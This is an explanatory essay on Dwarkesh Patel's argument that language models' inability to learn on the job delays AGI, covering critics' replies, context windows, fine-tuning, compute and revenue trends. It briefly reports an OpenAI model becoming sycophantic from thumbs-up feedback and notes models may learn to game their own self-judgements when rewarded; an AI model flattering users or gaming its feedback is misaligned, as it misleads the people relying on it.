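# Dwarkesh Patel's continual-learning objection to short AGI timelines

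## What Patel argued in June 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and people in the field call a forecast of its arrival a timeline. One argument against short timelines is that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, mostly don't get better at a job by doing it, as people do. A model can edit the same customer's documents for a year and make the same mistake on the last day as on the first. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience and feedback during use.

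Dwarkesh Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he interviews AI researchers and other thinkers at length. He has published an oral history of AI but is not an AI researcher. He built a June 2025 essay around this point, and has since sharply shortened his forecast. In November 2026, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. But he did not withdraw his objection about learning. Later that month, Patel (2026) wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor."

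### Why a correction disappears

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are learned in training and determine how it processes text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers have the model predict the next word or fragment of a word in billions or trillions of examples, and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

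Developers then train the model further on chosen data or tasks, which is called fine-tuning. For instance, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-rays. In another method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. RLVR suits mathematics and programming because a program can compare an answer with the right one or run code to test whether it works.

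After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and everyone who uses that version uses the same weights. The contents of the context window vary. This window holds the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied, and standing instructions known as the system prompt. Models are good at adapting to this material, an ability called in-context learning. If a user tells a model that they hate semicolons, it will probably stop using them. But the weights haven't changed, so the semicolons will return in a new session that doesn't include the remark.

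Some products reduce the problem by saving notes about a user and inserting them into later sessions. Developers also gather feedback and periodically update their models, but customers have no say over what goes into the updates. Neither works much like a new employee learning the job. *Introducing Nested Learning*, a Google Research post (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but cannot form lasting new ones.

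### The argument and the evidence for it

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, did not number his premises, but the argument runs as follows:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Models do not improve in this way.
3. Users have no adequate way to teach them.
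4. No obvious method will fix this within a few years.
5. So models will not replace most white-collar workers soon.

Patel drew his evidence from the more than one hundred hours he estimated he had spent trying to build small tools for producing his podcast. He wanted models to rewrite automatic transcripts so that they read well, pick out clips worth posting on Twitter, and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the models 5/10 at these tasks, even though the tasks are short and have language as both input and output, which should suit a language model as well as anything does.

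The essay-writing sessions show Patel's objection most clearly. The model's suggestions for the first few paragraphs would be bad, so he would rewrite a paragraph from scratch, tell the model bluntly that its version was no good, and paste in his own. After that, its suggestions for the next paragraph could be quite good. The model could pick up his taste fairly quickly, but he had to start again once the session ended.

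This is thin evidence for a claim about all white-collar work. One person, in one small business, scored a handful of writing and editing tasks by feel. The score also doesn't show whether a model does mediocre work because it can't learn from its employer or because it wasn't good enough in the first place. It would help to know how a newly hired human editor scored in the first week and again after six months, but Patel reported only that his editors had become extremely good.

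Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned both points in a comment on the essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He guessed that something other than the inability to learn on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks. In programming, he said, the models of the time could not match a person given three hours, typically because they got confused or were bad at working on their own. He still agreed with much of the essay, including its scepticism about mass automation without further progress.

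Better evidence that models don't improve with practice came a year later. *The future of AI*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, includes a July 2026 test in which frontier models played the board game *Earthborne Rangers* 30 times. They didn't improve across those games and scored far below expert humans. Playing a board game is different from doing a job, but the test measured change over repeated attempts, which a single mark out of ten can't do.

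### The saxophone lesson

To explain why better instructions wouldn't help enough, Patel asked readers to imagine teaching a child the saxophone. Normally she blows into it, hears how it sounds and adjusts. Now suppose the teacher instead sends her away at the first mistake and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. A second student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. That student fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for a third.

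In Patel's saxophone analogy, each new student stands for a new session with the same model, and the notes stand for the system prompt. The notes keep improving, but every student starts as a beginner. Patel claimed that no amount of editing would make the notes good enough, because much of what a player learns by practising is never put into words.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. A child learning the saxophone starts with almost no skill, but Patel himself granted that a model may start out better than an average person at many tasks. Playing an instrument is also a physical skill, which is about the hardest kind to teach through written instructions. A podcast's house style is easier to describe. One of the main disputes about the essay became how much of an ordinary job is like playing the saxophone and how much could be put into notes or a very long context window.

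Patel also considered fine-tuning a model with reinforcement learning instead of relying on prompts, but someone would first have to build a training environment for each part of the job, with tasks to attempt and a way of scoring them. His human editors had needed no such environment because they noticed small things for themselves and thought about what the audience liked. He could imagine a smarter model that took general feedback and invented its own practice problems from it, but he thought this sounded very hard and doubted that it would work across many kinds of task.

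Patel had already raised the objection with two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. Douglas conceded that there was no evidence that models could learn new things as fast as people do, and that Patel had no way to give a model feedback that would change its weights. But he suspected that if someone built a feedback loop for the podcast, the models would become incredible at whatever Patel wanted. He expected learning on the job to start appearing within a year or two.

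Douglas also explained why an ordinary user's reactions make poor training material. When Claude wrote code for him, he would sometimes close a suggestion that was 90% right and copy out the part he wanted. A system that treated this as a rejection would learn the wrong lesson. He cited a recent episode in which an OpenAI model had become sycophantic as an example of how bad a signal the thumbs-up button can be.

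The simple approach would be to keep adjusting the weights as new data comes in, but Behrouz and Mirrokni note that this often causes "catastrophic forgetting", where a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. Patel's essay did not spell out this difficulty, but it supports his view that nobody had an obvious fix. It is little help in estimating how long a fix would take, and on that Patel was mostly reporting that he couldn't see one coming.

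### If progress had stopped in 2025

Patel and Anthropic's researchers disagreed most sharply about what would happen if AI research stalled completely and the world had only the methods of 2025. Bricken told Patel that white-collar tasks should still be automated within five years, and Douglas agreed. They reasoned that even if a company had to collect data to teach the model each task separately, the cost would be trivial compared with the salaries at stake.

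Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, though he accepted that models would do many tasks. Claude 4 Opus, then Anthropic's new model, could already rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the person learned his preferences. He thought more data would not change this very much, since a model that is decent at each of an employee's subtasks still can't build up the context that makes someone useful to a particular firm.

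Some of this gap comes from the two sides counting different things. Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about employment, and a firm can automate half of what its staff do without dismissing half of them. The rest comes from a disagreement about how much jobs have in common. Developers can collect examples of what an accountant needs to know at every firm and train it once into a model that all firms use, but somebody has to learn on the spot whatever is particular to the firm, the boss and the client. Neither side gave a measurement of how much of the job is particular in this way, so the 25% and the five years are both best read as informed guesses.

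### Two dates and a lopsided curve

Patel put numbers on his own expectations by naming the dates at which he would take a 50/50 bet:

- **2028** for an AI that does his small business's taxes from end to end, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. That includes tracking down receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices, filling out the form and sending it to the US tax authority.
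- **2032** for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work. After six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as deeply as a human editor would.

The tax forecast reflects his doubt that models could soon operate a computer reliably over long tasks. The later forecast sets a very high bar because of the word "any". Patel expected weaker versions well before then, since the labs have good reason to release whatever they have. Seven years also seemed to him long enough for a surprise, since OpenAI had only just released the first GPT seven years earlier.

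Patel also thought that solving continual learning would change the world very quickly. Human employees each learn one job at a time, but copies of a model could work in thousands of jobs and pool what they learned. He wrote that such a system might effectively become a superintelligence without any further improvement in its algorithms. He therefore expected enormous change in the decades ahead, although the lack of continual learning made him cautious about the next few years.

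This helps explain his remark that AGI timelines are "very lognormal." A lognormal curve climbs quickly to an early peak and then declines slowly, so the most likely single year for AGI comes before the date by which the odds reach 50%. Patel expected that shape because the computing power used to train the most advanced systems had grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade, and he thought this could not continue much beyond 2030. In *Dwarkesh Patel*, an interview on the Bankless podcast, he listed the limits as energy, capacity at the most advanced chip factories, and the share of GDP that training would consume. Once that growth ended, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones.

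Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in training compute has a 20% chance of producing AGI. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so the chance of AGI in any given year is roughly 13%. If growth slows to 1.4-fold a year, the same increase takes almost seven years and the yearly chance drops to about 3%.

The part about compute has held up fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth at about fivefold a year and judges that it could continue until around 2030, after which some experts expect chips, energy, data and capital to be harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise finds that the main trends can probably last until then. But there are signs that growth could slow sooner. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which on current trends will reach their useful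 limit of about nine months around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips only temporarily, by taking a larger share of them.

Patel's assumption about algorithms is less well supported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year, and says experts disagree about whether that pace can last. Progress could also speed up if AI systems took over much of the research, the possibility that later changed Patel's mind.

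Even in June 2025, Patel did not rule out very short timelines. He described his probability distributions as "super wide" and called a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with what people want) in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome" worth preparing for. He disagreed with people who were confident that AGI was only a couple of years away. In a Twitter thread reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he described his timelines as "slightly longer" than those of many of his guests.

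## Whether anything else can stand in for learning on the job

Most of Patel's critics disputed his third premise, that users have no adequate way to teach a model. Users can already leave a model notes, give it far more to read, or pay to train it further, and developers can train it on feedback from a job. None of these methods works quite like human learning, but they don't need to if they enable the model to do the work.

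### Notes and summaries

The easiest substitute for learning on the job is to give the model text to read. Chatbots rely on saved notes about their users, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 post that surveys these tools, also describes retrieval, in which software searches an outside store of documents and copies relevant passages into the context window. When a session outgrows the window, a coding agent replaces the earlier text with a short summary of the key decisions, changed files and unfinished tasks. This is called compaction, and it lets agents keep working for hours.

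Patel complained that notes lose whatever nobody thought to write down. He and Claude Code would work out an optimisation, but after he compacted the session into a summary, Claude Code would often undo the optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expected this problem to be worse outside programming, where less of the work is text.

Mowshowitz had run into the same problem but thought the obvious fix was to add a comment in the code explaining why an optimisation is there, as human programmers do. A model would see the comment whenever it considered removing the code. He admitted he didn't yet know if this worked. He was more confident about the essay-writing sessions. If a few paragraphs were enough to show the model Patel's style, Patel could save a set of such exchanges and load them at the start of every session.

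That answers the essay example well, since Patel himself says his style fits in the context window. It answers the video editor example less well, because after six months the editor knows things about the audience that nobody could easily list. Writing a code comment also requires noticing in advance what is worth keeping, which a new employee takes a while to learn too.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that newer models handle their stored notes better, though the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple that Claude ignored. So keeping notes, which Patel found too brittle in 2025, might become good enough as models improve, even if no one solves continual learning.

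### Very long context windows

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a large enough context window would make summaries unnecessary. He was responding to Patel's words, which an interviewer read to him in the Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, released at the end of July 2025. He saw no reason why a window couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, and thought this would fill many of the gaps. He also thought the gaps mattered less than Patel believed, because ten million Nobel-level biologists who could never absorb another textbook would still make a lot of breakthroughs. He said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", but did not describe that evidence.

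In February 2026 Amodei debated this question with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said programmers rarely complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company. A new engineer might need six months to understand a codebase, he said, but the model reads it into its context window. He considered in-context learning a little weaker and more short-term than human learning, and estimated that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He thought in-context learning, together with what models learn in training, might be enough for "a country of geniuses in a data center". He also thought there was a good chance that continual learning itself would be solved within a year or two.

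Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase already records most of what a newcomer has to learn. This seems right, and is a good reason not to generalise from programming to other jobs. But Amodei pointed out that an AI editor could study the history of past edits, watch old interviews, read viewers' comments on them and question the staff. Much of what an experienced editor knows has left traces, even if nobody wrote it up.

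Longer windows also have to work well. Patel told Amodei that window length had stayed near 128,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) for about two years, and that people found models worse at using anything much longer. He somewhat understated the length, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, notes that Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens. Amodei said that quality can suffer when developers train on shorter inputs than they let customers use, and called this an engineering problem.

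Very long contexts are a big engineering problem because a model keeps a store of intermediate results, called the key-value cache, that grows with every token it reads. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 26 June 2026), Patel gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model whose cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token. At a million tokens, the cache takes up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the weights occupy. Amodei's 100 million words would take at least 32 terabytes for a single user. Newer designs shrink the cache considerably, but in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) conclude from its growth that lasting knowledge has to move into the weights. They work at Baseten, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells infrastructure for running customised models.

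Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has an objection that would hold even if memory were unlimited. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) and the discussion below it, he asks whether a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed could use the subject after reading a few textbooks in its context window. A human student couldn't follow a sentence about row operations on matrices at first either, but weeks of study would change her brain and the sentence would make sense. The model's weights stay the same. It produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which Byrnes thinks is too few steps to work up from matrices to eigenvectors, and the books are just as unintelligible to it on the next pass.

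One commenter answered that the model could write its own explanations as it went and build on them in later passes. Byrnes replied that these would only be more textbook material. Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes did cite a view among mathematicians that models don't come up with useful new concepts, but he was writing in March 2026, before models solved some of the field's most famous problems, so this is now weaker evidence. And most jobs don't require anyone to master a new science. A video editor's first six months involve plenty of unfamiliar facts and preferences, but probably few concepts that are missing from the internet.

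Byrnes's title refers to a related argument. Suppose a model learns to imitate a game-playing program from a record of the program improving over a million training steps. The program improved by changing its weights, but once developers freeze the imitator's weights, it would have to reproduce that improvement without changing them. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice. In the post, he set aside the question of whether later reinforcement learning could turn such an imitator into a continual learner, though some readers take him to have shown that it can't. He does believe that it can't, according to a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten that quotes him. His argument about imitation also doesn't apply to a system whose developers keep training it during use, because its weights would change.

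### Fine-tuning for a firm or profession

Fine-tuning is how customers can change a model's weights today. The popular version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer reports that Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way, and that each set of extra weights takes only as much memory as a short phone video. A company could fine-tune a model for legal work, then for one country's law, then for a single firm. Many customers would share the first two stages and much of the cost, which makes this a better prospect for large law firms than for a podcast with a handful of staff.

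LoRA works for small adjustments but not for large changes in skill. Training all the weights allows bigger changes but risks catastrophic forgetting, so developers mix old training data in with the new. Either way, someone has to collect the examples first, and a firm may have to repeat the work when it moves to a better model.

This last problem may explain why so few employers bother. Mowshowitz observed that firms spend years training people, and that many employees aren't profitable for a long time. It would be foolish to invest that much in a model that a better one will soon replace. But the investment would start to make sense if progress stopped, which counts against Patel's estimate that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

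### Learning from feedback

Patel had dismissed reinforcement learning as nothing like the deliberate way people improve. In his comment at the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt replied that people may well learn in a similar way. They see for themselves or hear from a colleague that a piece of work went well or badly, and they adjust. A developer could train a model on the same two kinds of feedback.

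Greenblatt gave two reasons why this would currently work worse for a model than for a person. Models are less reliable at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for earning a good judgement. They also learn less from each attempt (lower sample efficiency). He considered both differences of degree, and both were improving, so in his view models weren't missing a special human mechanism. But he thought it plausible that better continual learning would come from building on in-context learning instead.

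Even if an AI differs from a person only in how fast it learns, that difference can make it useless as a worker. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined an assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person and had to be shown a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten. Developers can get around this when all their users teach the model the same thing. The Tab model in the code editor Cursor, which predicts a programmer's next edit, learns during use from whether people accept its suggestions. Patel notes that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and no single employer could provide close to that many.

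Greenblatt also inferred that a method that learned as efficiently as the best people, using the same amount of computation as a brain, would produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon. One such run could therefore fit more than 3,300 lifetimes of learning.

He concluded that, compared with a brain, models must either keep learning less from each example or use more computation on each one. Meanwhile, he expected developers to make up for poor sample efficiency by training models on huge numbers of practice tasks, and by having a model learn something once and then running many copies of it. He thought this would probably automate AI research before any model matched the best human learners.

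The exact ratio isn't very reliable. It falls to about 33 if a brain does a hundred times more computation than Greenblatt assumed. Thousands of lifetimes also wouldn't help much if they all taught the same things. But Greenblatt's reasoning shows how demanding Patel's 2032 milestone is. An AI that learns any white-collar job as quickly as a person does could be far more capable than employers need in order to replace most of their staff.

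### The million-fold gap

By June 2026, Patel was treating sample efficiency as the root of the problem. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimated that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. (Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years gives 210 million words.) He estimated that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and called the difference "close to a million fold".

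That figure holds only near the top of his range. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen 50,000 times as much text as a person, and it takes 200 trillion to reach a million. Either gap is enormous, and Patel considered several ways to explain it away:

- **Evolution.** Perhaps people start with billions of years of training behind them. Patel replied that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, mostly not coding for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution could have supplied a good learning method but not the equivalent of trained weights.
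- **The senses.** Counting sights and sounds would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this and are just as intelligent.
- **Size.** Larger models learn more from the same data, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections against perhaps 5 trillion weights in a leading model. Patel answered this one with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs.

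The formula, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, gives a model's prediction error as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and E is the error that would remain even if both were infinite. In a model that makes the best use of its computing budget, the size term is about 0.8 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.8 times as large for the same total error. With β at about 0.28, that reduces the data required by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), or a little over eight, which Patel rounds to ten. If the formula holds for models far larger than those used to fit it, making today's kind of model bigger can't close a gap of thousands of times or more.

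None of this shows that the gap matters at work. One reply, posted under the name oneill c, accepted the million-fold figure but said it was "measuring the wrong loop". Patel agreed that developers can afford extremely inefficient training because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. An employer cares how quickly the finished model learns from the material it is given, and by that measure models compare much more favorably with people.

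Training itself has improved largely because of better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting models on fairly easy questions. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-millionth of the run in Greenblatt's example, so the result may not carry over to leading models. But it fits Patel's suspicion that developers have given their models better data without making them much better at learning.

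### Moving a session into the weights

Patel conceded a lot to his critics in his essay of 26 June. He asked whether the six months of experience an employee might need to become productive could fit into a model's context window, in which case lasting changes to the weights might not be necessary. He left open whether enough reinforcement learning would produce an agent that could learn any job within a session.

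He still wanted the weights to change, partly because an ever-growing cache takes up more and more memory. He also thought that compressing experience helps people find general lessons in it, and that someone who recalls every detail can struggle with abstractions. And he thought it wasteful to discard what models encounter in use, which shows what organisations need and where models go wrong but does almost nothing to improve the next session. He estimated that serving customers takes 30% to 50% of a lab's computing power.

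In 2025 Patel had seen no obvious way to fit continual learning into current models. A year later he doubted that their design was the main obstacle, and described a method called on-policy self-distillation:

1. A model works through a long session and builds up useful context. This experienced version becomes the teacher.
2. The same model without that context, the student, attempts a real task.
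3. At each token of the student's attempt, software compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to what comes next.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's.

The method needs no automatic check of the final result, and the student gets a signal at every token instead of one score at the end. It also avoids training the model to recite everything that happened in the session, so the updates are smaller and better aimed and should overwrite fewer old skills. However, once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from that point. The teacher also has to have learned the right lessons. In Patel's picture of late 2027, the user judges this with a thumbs up or down at the end of the week, though Douglas had already told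 him that such feedback can be unreliable.

Patel called his second method "dreaming" and considered it much more speculative. A model would build a simulation of its workplace, practise there, and train on whatever succeeded. He cited EfficientZero as a precedent. This program could probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if both had two hours to practise, and it plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one. But an office is far harder to simulate than an Atari game, and a model that misunderstood its boss would learn to please a simulated boss who differed from the real one.

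Experiments with changing weights during use have shown some progress on forgetting. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes work on nested learning in which Behrouz and colleagues replaced some of the fixed parts of an 8-billion-weight Llama model with parts that update at different speeds, then trained the result on 15 billion more tokens. They then gave it material for learning two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model forgot the first language after it was given the second. With three update speeds, it did nearly as well on the first language as if it had never been given the second.

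An earlier Google design, Titans, adds a memory module that changes its own weights in response to surprising input. After fine-tuning, it scored above 90% at combining facts scattered through a million tokens of text. Its largest version had 760 million weights, tiny by current standards. Both experiments had encouraging results for memory, but neither tested whether a model improves at a job. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that nested learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less."

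### Forecasts and products

Researchers at the labs disagreed about how soon to expect further progress on continual learning. Transformer quotes Douglas predicting that it would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. It also reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that its absence was a major bottleneck. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought that researchers found the problem irresistible but didn't need to solve it. He expected bigger systems to become "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". If he is right, Patel's objection could no longer apply, even without any of the methods in Patel's June essay.

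Coding agents and chatbots mostly rely on saved notes, retrieval, compaction and longer context windows instead of updating the model's weights. In June 2026, Patel gave Cursor's Tab model as his example of learning during use. Labs have practical reasons to keep weights fixed. They can process many customers' requests together when all of them share one set of weights, and a model that learned from every conversation could learn abusive behavior or drift away from the version that passed its safety tests. Douglas's forecast does not expire for a few weeks, but in November Patel still couldn't use GPT-6 as his video editor.

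## What the labs' training methods and revenues show

Patel also looked for evidence in how the labs spend their money. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for reinforcement learning, where models learn to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use. Patel thought that there is no point in teaching models each skill in advance if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't.

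Labs now pay doctors and PhDs to write out example problems and reasoning. Patel quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared this practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, when specialists turned their knowledge into programs. Millidge took the need for this effort as a sign that models still lack the core of human learning.

### Macrophages and Excel

Patel recalled a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. The researcher called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model to do it. Patel thought that missed the point, because the lab would have to build a training pipeline for the way it prepares its own slides, then another for the next small task, and the effort would never be worthwhile, whereas a new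 human colleague would need only some guidance and practice.

The example shows why nobody will fine-tune a model for every small task, but perhaps the model doesn't need fine-tuning. The lab could put some labelled slides into the context window instead. If the model still couldn't tell the cells apart, the cause might be poor image recognition.

One reply is that it's cheaper to train a common skill once than to have a model learn it again for every customer. Patel agreed that this was true of browsers and other common tools, but he thought people underestimated how much of most jobs is specific to one company and changes from day to day. Nobody has measured how much of most jobs fits that description.

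The labs' spending is also weak evidence of what they expect. A lab that thought learning on the job was two years away would still want to sell a model that was good at Excel this year. One commenter at the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested that OpenAI had hired Wall Street staff to write training data because it wanted specialised products for high-paying customers. If so, the hiring would be weak evidence about its plans for AGI.

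Another reader asked whether practice in enough different environments might teach models how to learn. If so, models trained on more environments should pick up new tasks faster without further training. By June 2026 Patel had moved some way towards this view. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, he described RLVR as a way to make an agent competent enough to start gaining real experience. If RLVR can do that, a lab could sensibly pay for practice environments while expecting models to learn on the job soon, so the first half of his dilemma fails.

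The second half of the objection is stronger, at least if AGI means completely automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs. It still depends on the assumptions that notes and long context windows can't adequately make up for the lack of continual learning, and that the labs won't first build an automated researcher that solves the problem.

### Which tasks a model can practise

Patel was puzzled that models had improved much more slowly at using computers than at mathematics and code, since a program can easily check the result of a computer task, such as whether an order went through. He concluded that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it many times in parallel, from the same starting point, in a setting that behaves the same way each time.

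Programming is ideal for training agents because developers can remove a feature from a piece of software and give a thousand agents identical copies to work on. They can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. They can build imitations of Gmail or Slack for agents to practise on, but in June 2026 this still took a lot of human labour. Patel expected that to change once models could build accurate copies themselves.

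Nobody can build a copy of an election, a company launch or a court case and rerun it a thousand times to find out which decision mattered, and the real result may take months or years. Rob Wiblin reports a similar pattern in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to METR, which evaluates AI models, the amount of feedback available in a field seems to be the best predictor of how fast models improve at it.

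The labs are betting that skills from grindable tasks will carry over to other tasks. Patel called this an open question, though he took Amodei's remark about models trained on short inputs as a hint that they might not. If skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, they may not carry over from office tasks to building a business. The evidence is thin, and Patel admitted he might be reading too much into the remark.

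In December 2025 Patel also doubted that the labs could get far by scaling up reinforcement learning. Pre-training had improved along a smooth curve as computing power grew, but there was no well-established public trend for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). He quoted an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a gain similar to one GPT generation would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Ord inferred this from benchmark charts for OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models.

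If that compute grew fivefold a year, like training compute as a whole, a million-fold increase would take almost nine years. Models have improved much faster than this suggests. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. By November 2026, as Patel notes, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Wiblin also cites Epoch AI's index of 40 benchmarks, which has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it did before.

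Ord may still have been right about the method he was measuring, but his estimate was a poor guide to overall progress. Labs can also make better models by pre-training bigger ones, which is how Wiblin explains Anthropic's unusually large jump with its Mythos model in 2026. Better practice tasks could produce more improvement from the same compute. Ord's estimate remains more plausible for business than for mathematics, where practice takes few resources.

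### Four orders of magnitude

Patel also cited the labs' revenues as evidence. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thought firms would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. He wrote that the labs' revenues were "4 orders of magnitude off", a factor of 10,000, because the models were nowhere near as capable as people.

The factor was too large even then. Wiblin puts the industry's revenue at over $50 billion a year by mid-2026, and says the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing for six months at a rate of eightfold a year. Working backwards gives at least $18 billion a year in January. In the table, knowledge workers' wages are $30 trillion.

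| Date | Revenue, annual rate | Wages divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | at least $18 billion | at most 1,700 |
| Mid-2026 | over $50 billion | under 600 |
| End of 2026, Wiblin's July projection | over $200 billion | under 150 |

So the gap was about three orders of magnitude when Patel wrote, and may be close to two now. Even two overstates the gap, because AI companies wouldn't charge as much as the workers they replaced. At a tenth of the wage, all this work would bring in $3 trillion, only 15 times $200 billion. A chip shortage also holds revenue down. Wiblin notes that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% in the months after coding agents took off in December.

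In December 2025, Patel expected the labs to make significant progress on continual learning by 2030 and their models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars. If Wiblin's projection is right, revenue will reach that level about four years early. Wiblin thinks coding agents boomed without progress on continual learning. In his view, more data and computing power made models less likely to go wrong at each step of a long task, until delegating the task was quicker than doing it. Low revenue was a fair sign that models lacked something, but much of what they lacked seems to have been reliability rather than continual learning.

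### Slow firms or weak models

Patel rejected the explanation some people give for the remaining gap, that firms take a long time to adopt any technology. He called it "cope", an excuse for models that aren't good enough. He borrowed Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away. An AI as capable as a person should be even easier to take on, since it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes. It would also be less risky than hiring a person, because a firm could make as many copies as it liked of an AI that had already done the job well.

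Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, makes a better case for the slow-adoption view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting. He argues that agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences. And when AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the job shifts towards the tasks AI can't do. Cotra asks what would happen if skills learned from games, code and simulations transferred well to messier work. Narayanan accepts that such transfer would count against his view.

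Patel and Narayanan both think AI has to learn in the workplace, so their views are closer than the word "cope" suggests. Patel thinks models lack the ability to learn this way, while Narayanan sees the need for such learning as a reason for adoption to be gradual.

Tens of thousands of programmers took up coding agents within weeks once the agents were good enough, which gives Patel's objection some support. But a reader at the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out that Claude Code took serious engineering to build. Without it, Patel might have concluded that models were of little use for programming. Perhaps no one has yet built the equivalent for other professions.

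Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises a survey in which 78% of firms reported using AI, but executives saw close to zero net effect on employment over three years. US respondents expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year. Access to AI clearly isn't the main obstacle for these firms. The survey doesn't show whether the models are too limited or the firms haven't reorganised around them, as Mowshowitz expects people to do over time.

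### Trials of whole jobs

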